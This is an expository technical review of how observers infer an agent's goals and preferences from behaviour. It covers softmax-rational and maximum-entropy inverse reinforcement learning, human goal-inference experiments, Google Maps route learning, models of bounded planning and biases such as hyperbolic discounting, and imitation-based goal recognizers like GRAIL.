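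The 2008 version measured the entropy of whole paths, including randomness from chance events outside the agent's control. Maximising it favours actions with uncertain results, which makes the modelled agent seem risk-seeking. The 2010 version uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. The two versions give the same results when actions always have their intended effect.

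In that case, and without discounting, the probability of a complete path is proportional to exp(β × its total reward). This corrects a fault in Ramírez and Geffner's formula, which gave the same score to a goal with two lowest-cost routes as to one with 3,003. Under the maximum-entropy rule, routes of equal cost are equally probable, so each of the 3,003 has a probability of at most 1 in 3,003, while each of the two can have one close to 1 in 2.

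### An error or a preference?

Kang proves that the two derivations give the same values and policy for any reward function when the scales of the shocks and the entropy match, so we can't tell from a record of states and actions, however long, which derivation is true of the agent. But the two derivations explain a surprising action very differently.

Suppose the walker is going to A and takes the stairs, which add two steps to his route. On the econometric account, he did so because of a benefit that the observer could not see. The average shock to an action, given that the agent chose it, is −(1/β) × log π(a | s), which for the stairs is 2.13, so on average this benefit is worth slightly more than the two extra steps. Gleave and Toyer, by contrast, describe maximum-entropy methods as modelling such actions as random mistakes, in which case the walker wasted two steps.

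This matters to anyone who wants to help him. A navigation app will direct him to the lane if it treats his choice of the stairs as a mistake, but not if it treats that choice as a preference.

Rawat and Rust prefer the econometric account and question why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* attributes a third account to Ortega and Braun (2013), in which the agent begins with no preference among its actions and has limited energy to work out which is best. The softmax rule is then the best policy it can achieve, and β reflects how much energy it can use. Taking the stairs would still be a mistake, but avoiding it would have taken more thought than it was worth.

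Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, always treats the surprising action as an error. The observer assigns a prior probability to every possible reward function and uses the softmax rule to calculate how probable the demonstrations would be under each. A sampling program then draws reward functions in proportion to their probability given the data. The observer can see from the range of samples how uncertain the reward function remains. Gleave and Toyer consider this an advantage over maximum-entropy methods, which return a single reward function, but note that the Bayesian method is hard to apply to large problems.

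The two methods also calculate Q differently. Ramachandran and Amir use the ordinary Bellman equation, so their agent may slip now but plans as if it will choose perfectly from the next step onwards. A third variant appears in Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, where the agent allows for its own future slips and counts them as costs. The walker shows the difference. Before he sets out for A, his position has these values:

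| How Q is calculated | What the agent expects of its own choices | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bellman equation | They will be perfect | −4 |
| Soft Bellman equation | They will suit its hidden preferences | −3.87 |
| Baker and colleagues (2007) | They will include costly slips | −4.24 |

The last two values differ by 0.37, which is the entropy of his choice between the stairs and the lane. On the econometric account, this is also the average benefit he gets from the shocks.

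These differences can change the probability of a path. Suppose three routes to a goal cost the same, and two of them share a street before they divide. Under the ordinary equation the two first steps are equally good, so the separate route has a probability of 1/2 and the other two have 1/4 each. Under the soft equation all three have 1/3, because the shared street leads to more options. Rawat and Rust regard the first result as a bias in the Bayesian method, but that result would be correct for an agent that chooses at random at each junction without thinking about what comes later.

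### How closely people's inferences follow the rule

Psychologists used the softmax rule to study whether people assume something like it when they watch others. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2006), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, called it a "soft" principle of rationality and drew on earlier experiments with infants. In one, infants watched a shape jump over an obstacle to reach an object. When the obstacle was no longer in the way, they looked longer if the shape still jumped than if it went straight, as if they had expected the shorter path.

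In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker and colleagues reported three larger experiments with adults. The volunteers watched small circles, described as intelligent aliens, move through simple mazes. In the first two experiments, the maze was a 17-by-9 grid with three goals, A, B and C, and a wall in the middle that sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

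The researchers compared these ratings with four models, all of which used the softmax rule:

- The fixed-goal model assumes that the agent pursues one goal until it gets there.
- The changing-goal model allows the agent to switch goals after any step.
- The subgoal model allows the agent to visit one other place on the way.
- The last-move model looks only at the most recent step and ignores the rest of the path.

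In the first experiment, 16 people judged 99 animations. Their ratings depended on what the agent could have done as well as on what it did. When the agent went around a wall that had a gap, people thought goal B was less likely than before, because an agent going to B would have used the gap. Later on some of these paths, the latest step fitted goals A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the last-move model gave them about equal probabilities. If the next step was clearly towards B, people changed their minds at once. The fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability, because it weighted the earlier steps as heavily as the latest one.

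In the second experiment, another 16 people saw each path in full and judged which goal the agent had in mind at an earlier point. Under the fixed-goal and subgoal models, the answer had to be the same at every point on a path, but people's answers varied from point to point. In the third experiment, 23 people watched an agent make up to four trips to the same goal and predicted its route from a new starting place. If it had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same square, they expected it to do so again. They were surer of this when the detour was larger and had happened more often.

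The table gives the correlation between each model and people's average judgements, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best-fitting β is in brackets where the paper reports it.

| Model | Judging the goal during the path | Judging the goal afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 (0.5) | 0.57 (0.5) | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 (2) | 0.95 (0.5) | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 (2.5) | 0.58 (1) | 0.96 (5) |
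| Last move | 0.96 (2.5) | 0.91 (2.5) | 0.54 |

No single model matched people best in every experiment. Baker and colleagues calculated how probable all the animations in each experiment were under each model. The model that made them most probable was always the one that matched people best, so people may have been choosing the kind of goal that best explained what they had seen.

The fitted values of β call for some caution because they partly measure what the observer's account of goals leaves out. In the first experiment, the same ratings gave a β of 0.5 with fixed goals and 2 with changing goals. A fixed-goal observer has to attribute every detour to noise, whereas a changing-goal observer can explain some of them. The ratings also don't determine β very precisely. In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4 on a similar task. With a one-in-four chance of switching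 goals at each step, the correlation stayed between 0.92 and 0.98.

The researchers designed the paths themselves, so there was also no real goal to infer correctly. A high correlation means that people reason as if agents were nearly rational, not that agents are. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that human action may often be irrational, and suggest that people's ideas about it could be simpler than the reality, as their ideas about physics are.

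*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) found similar agreement in a harder setting. In its experiment, 120 people watched a human and a robot work together to fetch one of four gems, which sometimes meant finding keys and unlocking doors. Half of them also saw an instruction from the human to the robot, such as a request to unlock the blue door. The researchers modelled the pair as a single agent with a shared plan, and used a language model to estimate how probable each instruction would be under that plan. They tried nine values of β from 1/16 to 16, and β = 1 fitted best overall. The model's inferences had a correlation with people's judgements of 0.925 from actions alone and 0.965 with instructions. In one example without instructions, the model had ruled out the green gem by the twentieth step, while people still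 thought it possible.

### Routes on Google Maps

The largest known field application is in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023) set out to learn which routes travellers prefer when they balance travel time against factors such as road type, surface and distance. They modelled the world's roads as a Markov decision process with 200 million states, each a stretch of road. Rawat and Rust report that the model had 360 million parameters and used data from 110 million trips.

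Solving the soft Bellman equation at that scale takes a lot of computation, so Barnes and colleagues devised a compromise that allows for random choices during the first few steps away from the traveller's actual route, then assumes the best route for the rest of the journey. Their method is equivalent to an older method that assumes perfect planning when there are no random steps, to a version of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning when there is one, and to the maximum-entropy method when the number is unlimited. They could therefore compare the methods directly on trips in a selection of cities. The table shows how often the best version of each method predicted the exact route.

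| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with penalties set by hand | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Learned rewards, perfect planning | 48.5% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| Barnes and colleagues' compromise | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Learning the rewards produced most of the gain. Allowing for random choices added a few points, and the specific softmax method made little difference.

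The main result is an improvement in route quality of 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers. These are relative gains in the share of trips that the model matched exactly. Worldwide, that share rose from 42.8% to 49.6% for cars, so about half of car trips still differed somewhere from the predicted route.

The model's predictions are impressive and were good enough for Google to use, but they do not show that it found travellers' true preferences. Barnes and colleagues point out that many reward functions can produce the same trips, so methods like theirs need an extra principle, such as maximum entropy, to select one. A model with more parameters than stretches of road could also learn that people avoid a particular street without learning why. And some travellers were presumably just following the app's directions, since the trips came from people who had navigation switched on.

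### Errors that repeat

The main objection to the softmax rule is that real errors are not random. People repeat the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose the walker goes to A every morning and always takes the stairs because he wrongly believes that the lane is flooded. An observer with equal priors and β = 1 sees him take the stairs ten days running. Each day multiplies the odds in favour of B by 0.731 / 0.119, or about 6.1. After ten days, the observer puts the odds that he is going to B at roughly 75 million to one.

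More data makes this observer more confident without correcting its mistake, because the softmax rule treats each morning's choice of the stairs as an independent error. Attributing that choice to a hidden preference doesn't solve the problem, because the shocks in Rust's derivation are also independent. A walker who always prefers the stairs for the view would mislead the observer in the same way.

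*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) extends the objection by arguing that if the softmax rule cannot explain people's behaviour even when the observer knows their reward function, the observer cannot expect to recover the right reward function by inverting the rule. It instead applies the softmax idea to whole policies rather than single actions, so that an agent with an odd habit keeps it. This predicted people's behaviour better than the ordinary rule did in the paper's experiments. *Human irrationality* (2021) also found that assuming random errors badly harms inference when the real errors are systematic.

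Another weakness of the rule, unrelated to repetition, is that the odds between two actions depend only on their own values, whatever else is available. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the softmax rule as violating it, but the rule satisfies it. If the council opened a second lane to A, identical to the first, the probability under the rule that a walker going to A takes the stairs would fall from 0.119 to 0.063, even though a duplicate lane should hardly affect that choice. The soft Bellman equation has the same flaw, because it counts near-identical routes as separate options.

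Defenders reply that the observer can assume a β below 1, which makes the observer less confident whatever the cause of the errors. With β = 0.1, ten mornings on the stairs would favour B by less than five to one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this reply on behaviour with known biases, including a tendency to favour immediate rewards. It compared an observer who assumed β = 1, one who first fitted β to the behaviour and one who knew the true bias. Fitting β helped, but the paper concludes that even a well-chosen β cannot always capture systematic errors.

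The walker example shows why. As long as β is positive, every morning he takes the stairs is still evidence for B, and a lower β only means the observer takes longer to reach the wrong answer. To conclude that the walker is going to A, the observer would have to consider that the walker might be mistaken about the lane. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues on similar grounds that random noise cannot account for all the ways people fall short of the best choice, and that inferring what they value will require richer models of how they think.

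## Modelling how the agent plans and goes wrong

People often plan only the next few steps because working out a complete plan takes effort. Someone might lock themselves out of the house, for example, because they didn't think far enough ahead to notice that they would need a key to get back in. Such mistakes tend to have a pattern, which an observer who models the planning itself can use as evidence of the person's goals.

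Failed attempts show why an observer needs to model how the agent plans and goes wrong. Someone rattling a locked front door obviously wants to get inside. But an observer who compares plan costs will find no plan that now leads inside, and so will rule out the one goal that explains the rattling. The softmax rule does little better, because when no action can reach the goal, it treats every action as equally useless and the observer learns nothing more by watching. Yet small children can infer goals from failure. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* cites an experiment in which 18-month-olds offered help to adults after watching them fail.

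Assuming that the agent plans a little at a time also has a practical advantage, because the observer can then plan a little at a time too. An observer who assumes that the agent's plans are good has to find a good plan for every candidate goal, which may take far more thought than the agent put in.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

The paper's method, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, begins with a model of an agent that plans by A* search, a standard route-finding algorithm. The agent explores possible states one at a time. For each state it estimates the total cost of a plan that passes through it, which is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess, called a heuristic, at the cost of the rest. Ordinary A* always explores the state with the lowest estimate next. The modelled agent chooses a state with probability proportional to

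exp(−estimated total cost / search noise)

This applies the softmax rule to the agent's thinking instead of its movements. At the usual noise level of 0.1, a state with an estimate one unit higher is about 22,000 times less likely to be considered next. Most of the agent's mistakes therefore come from a poor heuristic or from stopping too soon.

Each time the agent plans, it draws a random budget, the maximum number of states it will explore, which averages 38 with the usual settings. If the search reaches the goal within the budget, the agent has a complete plan. Otherwise, it takes a route to the last state it explored, which usually looks promising. It follows this partial plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, then plans again with a new budget. In a maze, the heuristic that guides the search might be the distance to the goal, ignoring locked doors. An agent that relies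 on it will tend to head for the goal and find out about a locked door when it reaches it.

The observer cannot see the agent's plans, and there are too many possible ones to consider them all. It therefore keeps a sample of hypotheses, known as particles. Each particle consists of a goal, a plan that the agent might have in mind and a weight. When a new observation arrives, the observer takes these steps:

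1. If a particle's plan has run out, extend it by running the agent's planner with a fresh budget.
2. Predict the next state from each plan, and multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the observation given that prediction.
3. Divide every weight by the total. The probability of a goal is then the sum of the weights of the particles that share it.
4. If a few particles hold most of the weight, copy the heavy ones and drop the light ones.

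After this last step, the observer can also revise some particles. It may try a goal close to where the agent is now, or replan from around the point where the predicted path diverged from the observed one. This lets the observer reconsider a goal it has dropped. An acceptance test keeps the revisions consistent with Bayes' rule.

The paper tests the method on a puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems, in which an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Each key opens one door and is then used up. In one example the agent wants the blue gem, and needs two keys at the bottom of the maze to get it. It picks up a different key, walks past the door to the red gem, ignores the two keys and, at step 19, turns towards the first door in front of the blue gem. At step 21 it uses its only key on that door, so it can no longer reach the gem.

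When the agent picks up the first key, the observer is unsure which of the three gems is the goal. It rules out red when the agent passes the red gem's door. The turn at step 19 makes blue the most probable goal, because a short search that ignores doors often produces a plan leading that way, and blue remains the most probable after the failure. A softmax observer gives red the highest probability both before and after the key is gone, and its probabilities then stop changing because no gem is reachable. An observer that compares plan costs returns to equal probabilities for all three gems, although it had already ruled out red.

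Backtracking causes a milder version of the same problem. In another example, the agent opens a door, then turns back for a second key that it needs to reach the blue gem. Sequential Inverse Plan Search switches its inferred goal from yellow to blue when the agent turns back. The softmax observer is slower to switch because it assumes the agent errs at random, and such an agent might well undo its own steps. The cost comparison is also slow because the added cost of the detour keeps counting against blue long after the agent's intention is clear.

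People's guesses on this path had a correlation of 0.99 with those of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.80 with those of the softmax observer. Across ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51. The study was a small pilot with eight people according to the main text and five according to the supplement.

The results of the larger tests are less favourable. For inefficient paths, the table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way along, and the average computing time per step.

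| Task | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Softmax rule | Cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, 3 goals | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems, 3 goals | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Spelling words with blocks, 5 goals | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Attacks on computer servers, 20 goals | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 330 s |

The cost comparison was the most accurate method on every task, even though the researchers generated these paths with the planning model that Sequential Inverse Plan Search assumes. However, it took three to twelve times as long as Sequential Inverse Plan Search. The softmax rule did badly on the last three tasks mainly because the program could not finish calculating the values of so many states. When the researchers gave the program the paths in advance, so that it could calculate values mainly for the states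 that mattered, the rule scored 75% or more on every task. The evidence for modelling limited planning therefore comes from the speed of Sequential Inverse Plan Search and from cases where the agent fails, which most of these tasks don't allow.

The method could also infer goals from behaviour that its model had not produced. On paths from five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% in the spelling task. Its accuracy was only 43% for agents that used a very crude heuristic to stack blocks. Giving the observer the correct heuristic did not help, since these agents behaved almost randomly.

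### Mistakes about goals and slips of the hand

An agent in this model always follows its plan and never loses track of its goal. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds mistakes in both actions and goals. At each step, the agent has a small chance of doing something it did not plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It also has a small chance of swapping its goal for a similar one, like someone who means to spell "fiery" but has "firey" in mind, and it may correct the confusion later.

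In the first experiment, the researchers analysed the guesses of 18 people who watched 16 paths through gem puzzles. On one path, the agent used a key on the first door to the red gem and left itself unable to open the second. People became confident about red as soon as the first door opened, though they knew the agent would never get there. At the same moment, the softmax model's estimate shifted from red towards yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

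In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks and guessed its goal. When the agent stacked "paer", they inferred that it was trying to spell "pear". The softmax model rated "reap" as more likely, which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.86 in the second, higher overall than that of any alternative model.

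Alanqary and colleagues also removed one kind of mistake from the model at a time. In the gem puzzles, a model without planning mistakes did much worse when the agent planned badly, and a model without slips did much worse when the agent slipped. But simpler models matched people slightly better than the full model on slips in the gem puzzles, and on both slips and planning mistakes in the spelling task. The softmax model did well on those planning mistakes, probably because the agent only had to undo one or two moves. Random noise seems to be good enough for errors that the agent quickly corrects. A planning model is worth using when errors last a long time or can't be undone.

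People did not need to diagnose a mistake to infer the agent's goal. When Alanqary and colleagues asked directly, people noticed a mistake 81% of the time in the gem puzzles and 70% in the spelling task, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time.

### Inferring how far ahead an agent thinks

Some agents think further ahead than others. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer this limit from behaviour along with the rewards. Their observer calculates the probability of an action as

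P(a | s) = Σ P(b | agent) × π_b(a | s)

where b is a search budget and π_b is the policy of an agent that stops thinking after b steps. The sum runs over all the budgets that the observer considers. This sounds slow, but many search methods can stop at any point and give a usable answer. A search to depth 20 passes through every smaller depth on the way, so one run supplies all the policies.

This model can explain behaviour that the softmax rule cannot. Suppose an agent prefers one prize to another when both are in plain view, but goes for the lesser prize when the better one is just as near as before but harder to find. The values and path costs are the same in both cases, so the softmax rule predicts the same choices, whereas an agent with limited search may never find the better prize.

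Jacob and colleagues first simulated five agents with budgets of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps in mazes with five exits. Their method recovered the budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. But the method used the correct model of how the agents searched, because the researchers had generated the data with that model.

The budget model's advantage nearly disappeared with human data. In one test, a speaker described one of three colours for a listener to pick out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person would understand the words. When the researchers grouped players by skill, the budget model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time and the softmax version 83.9%. When they grouped the games by difficulty, the budget model got 82.7%, below the softmax version's 83.5%. A model without this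 reasoning got 83.3%.

The other test was on chess games between people. The budget model predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for an existing model that varied how much players trusted their search over their first instincts. The inferred budgets plausibly rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time on the clock. This result shows that an observer can measure the limits of an agent's thinking when the goal is known, as it is in chess, but it is weaker evidence that the observer can infer the goal and the limits together.

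### Goals that nobody listed

People can guess why a friend has walked into the kitchen without going through a list of the many possible reasons. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended Sequential Inverse Plan Search to goals that the observer must generate itself. The observer again guesses which word an agent is spelling with blocks, but the word can now be any English word that the blocks allow, which gave between 145 and 807 candidates.

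The observer first proposes words that would complete whatever the agent has just stacked, using statistics about which letters tend to occur together. It then works out how a limited planner would go about spelling each word, and gives the word a weight:

weight = (probability of the word, the plans and the observed actions) / (probability of proposing the word)

Dividing by the second probability stops a word from gaining weight just because it was easy to think of. If the agent puts I on top of N and K, the observer may propose "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, the letters still suggest "pink", but someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the P, so the observer drops the word.

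Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this method's guesses with those of 100 people on 16 problems, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random halves of the human group scored 0.44 with each other. The method scored 0.35 when it kept only two hypotheses at a time. Weighing every possible word scored 0.31, and proposing words without checking them against the actions scored between 0.30 and 0.32. These differences are small, and the researchers had excluded 175 of the 800 sets of responses because people never updated their guesses or never removed any. That may have made the remaining responses look more like careful reasoning. Still, the method gave the true word at least as much probability on average as weighing every possible word did, while using a tiny fraction of the hypotheses.

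Robots that learn from demonstrations must consider even more possible goals, because a task can include an order of steps and conditions to maintain along the way. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents the demonstrator's intention as a short computer program. The program takes a description of a scene and returns instructions for a planner, such as placing the utensils upright in the pot in order of size. A vision-language model, which handles images and text, is given one to three demonstrations and proposes candidate programs. A planner scores them, and the vision-language model uses the scores to write better ones.

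To score a program, the planner generates other ways of doing the same task, because a detour is evidence of an intended step only if the demonstrator could have taken a more direct route. It applies the softmax rule twice, first to the choice of strategy and then to the exact movements. The cost of a strategy is

−(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × cost) over sampled attempts)

with failed attempts counting as zero in the average. A strategy therefore does well if there are many cheap ways to carry it out, and one lucky attempt is not enough. The score also rewards programs for being specific. Suppose someone puts a mug on a coaster and keeps it upright the whole time. "Put the mug on the coaster" fits what happened, but few of the easy ways of doing that would also keep the mug upright, so the observer should prefer a program that includes this condition.

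Zandonati and colleagues tested the programs on new scenes in a two-dimensional simulation. After three demonstrations of spatial tasks, the inferred program produced the right behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 22% for a vision-language model without the planner's scores. After one demonstration, the figures were 30% and 19%. On tasks that also involved counting or conditions, they were 24% and 14% after three.

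The researchers then used a real robot arm on four long tidying and sorting tasks. One demonstration was enough to identify the intention in three of the four. Three demonstrations raised the rate of correct planned behaviour in new scenes from 42% to 57%, while the version without planner scores reached 10%. Four tasks are too few for precise estimates, but the large gap between the versions suggests that even a model with plenty of common sense about what people want benefits from checking whether their actions would have been a sensible way to get it.

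### Temptation and false beliefs

People make some mistakes that more time to think would not fix, such as giving in to temptation or acting on false beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) includes both in its model of the agent.

They represent temptation by hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward U that arrives after a delay d is worth

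U / (1 + k × d)

now, where k sets how impatient the agent is. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10. From the agent's home the doughnut is 3 steps away and the café is 5, so their present values are 6/4 = 1.5 and 10/6 = 1.67. The agent sets off for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop the values are 6 and 10/3 = 3.33, and the agent goes in. An agent with an ordinary discount factor γ never changes its mind like this. It prefers the café whenever 10 × γ² is greater than 6, at home and at the door alike.

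The agent's behaviour also depends on whether it foresees the temptation. A Naive agent assumes that its later choices will follow its present preferences, so it sets out for the café by the route past the doughnut shop and may give in when it gets there. A Sophisticated agent predicts that it would give in, and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

In the main example, an agent called Alice heads for the café but ends up in a doughnut shop, even though an identical shop was closer to her starting point. This route is inefficient whichever place she wanted. The observer infers her preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise level together, and concludes that she is either very erratic or Naive. If she is Naive, she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by enough to resist temptation.

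Evans and colleagues then gave the observer three episodes in which an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The observer's probability that the agent preferred the café was 0.59. A model without temptation implied that the agent preferred doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise. The figure of 0.59 is only slightly better than even, and it depends on the observer's prior probability of noise. But the two models favour opposite conclusions, so a program that recommends lunch could make different recommendations depending on which model it used.

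People seem to reason similarly. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people earlier episodes that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to rate explanations of the two routes. Participants gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it.

Steinhardt and Evans, writing on the Alignment Forum, give procrastination as another case. They imagine someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, an observer who allows only for random errors is very confident that she doesn't think the task is worth the effort. When she finally does it, this observer attributes the whole sequence to random error and returns roughly to its original estimate. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care about the task.

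Modelling false beliefs lets the observer account for the walker who takes the stairs to A every morning because he wrongly thinks the lane is flooded. Suppose the softmax observer, still with β = 1, allows a 5% chance that a person going to A believes the lane is flooded, and assumes that anyone who believes this always takes the stairs. P(A) is then 0.18 after one morning, 0.53 after ten and 0.96 after twenty. A softmax walker going to B would sometimes take the flat road, so a long unbroken run of taking the stairs suggests that something permanent is keeping him off the other route.

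### Too many ways to explain an action

But the observer chose the false belief that gave the right answer. Suppose it also allows a 5% chance that a person going to B thinks the flat road is flooded. That belief explains the unbroken run just as well. P(A) is now 0.35 after ten mornings, and it never rises above 0.5 however long the observer watches. Each added bias gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour, and with enough biases it could reconcile almost any action with almost any goal.

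Bayes' rule offers some protection because an unusual bias starts with a low probability. The observer turns to it only when simpler explanations have predicted the behaviour poorly, as they had by the tenth morning. Psychologists also have independent evidence for some biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, which was an established model of human choice long before anyone used it to infer goals. The observer can also test its explanation by using it to predict what the agent will do next.

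A model can predict a person's actions well and still be wrong about their goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person just likes boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal but a slightly wrong account of how the work leads to it could easily do worse, in which case selecting the model that best predicts actions would select the wrong goal.

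The list of biases also has no obvious end. Alanqary and colleagues leave open which other mistakes people recognise in one another, and researchers keep adding candidates. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory, but assumes both the agent and the observer know how the world works. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) recovers what simulated drivers fail to pay attention to, but assumes the observer already knows their rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that some methods can recover such an agent's preferences under certain assumptions about how it learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

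Each of these models holds something fixed to infer the rest. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) argue in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that this is unavoidable. They recommend choosing openly which parts of the model to fix as a standard, learning the others, and describing the agent's behaviour relative to that standard. For example, an observer could fix how much the walker dislikes long routes and learn what he believes about the lane. Another observer could assume he knows the lane is dry and learn from the same mornings how much he dislikes the lane.

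## Learning the agent's habits from examples whose goals are known

An observer who has already watched the walker on trips with a known destination may not need a model of his costs, beliefs or biases. Suppose he took the stairs on 18 of 20 known trips to A and on 5 of 20 known trips to B. If he now takes the stairs again, and the priors are equal,

P(A) = 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.25) = 0.78.

This still uses Bayes' rule, but the likelihoods come from counting past trips instead of from an assumed planner. The calculation is the same whether the walker hates mud, wrongly believes that the lane is flooded, or likes the view from the top of the stairs.

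A hand-built model of bias covers only the biases that somebody thought to include. Examples with known goals show which habits go with which goal, even when nobody has a theory of those habits. Most real tasks have too many states for the observer to simply count what the agent does in each one, so the observer trains a program to generalise from the examples.

### One policy for each goal

Some earlier recognisers also learned a policy for each goal, but not from the agent's past behaviour. *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning* (Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi, 2022) introduced GRAQL, which learns by trial and error in a simulator. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and gradually estimates the value Q(s, a) of each action a in state s. Dividing each action's value by the sum of the values for that state gives the action's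 probability.

One of GRAQL's scoring formulas, used in the comparisons below, sums π × log π over the observed actions, where π is the probability that a goal's policy gives each action. GRAQL then picks the goal with the lowest total. This works only while π stays below about 0.37. Above that, π × log π rises again, so an action the policy was certain to take scores 0, the same as one it would never take.

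Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, used neural networks instead of a table of values, so their recogniser, DRACO, can handle continuous movements such as a robot arm's. It compares each observed action with one drawn from the policy for each goal. They point out that these policies don't have to be optimal, as long as each one is more like the agent's way of pursuing that goal than like its way of pursuing any other.

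Strong habits can break that condition. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Going north first or east first to the shop takes the same time, but the person prefers to go north first, through a park. If the person sets off east, an observer who assumes only efficient behaviour can't tell which destination they are heading for, but one who knows about the preference can infer that they are probably going to work.

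GRAIL learns such habits by imitation:

1. For each candidate goal, collect past paths of the agent pursuing that goal, and train a separate policy to imitate them.
2. For each state on a new partial path, calculate the action that each policy predicts.
3. Score each goal by −(1/T) × Σ (predicted action − observed action)², where T is the number of observed actions and each action is represented by numbers.
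4. Choose the goal with the highest score.

Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the agent's action from the state. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the agent's, and improves the policy until the second network can no longer tell them apart. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) works similarly but also produces a reward function. The two adversarial methods need a simulator during training, but none of the three needs one to score a new path.

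### Biased, wasteful and efficient agents

The first test used a grid version of the park example, with one goal to the north-east and one to the south-east. The simulated agent always went north first to reach the northern goal and east first to reach the southern one. The researchers trained each policy on seven paths and kept three more per goal for testing. Given 20% to 40% of a path, all three versions of GRAIL identified every goal correctly, while GRAQL did no better than chance.

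This was an easy test for imitation, because the agent's first move revealed its goal. GRAQL also did worse than it should have. A step north takes the agent away from the southern goal, so even a plain cost comparison would identify the northern goal. An observer needs to know the agent's habit only for paths that began by going east.

In a second test, before each action the agent made turns that cancelled each other out. The table compares the results with those for efficient paths. The F1 score combines the share of the recogniser's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

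| Agent | Goals | Share of path seen | GRAQL | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 2 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Efficient | 6 | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Efficient | 6 | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Wasteful | 2 | 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Wasteful | 6 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

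GRAQL, which assumes the agent is efficient, worked well when that was true. It beat every version of GRAIL with two or four goals, however much of the path it saw. With six goals and 10% of the path, it scored 0.51 to behavioural cloning's 0.37, but both adversarial methods scored higher than GRAQL. When the agent was wasteful, imitation did clearly better with six goals.

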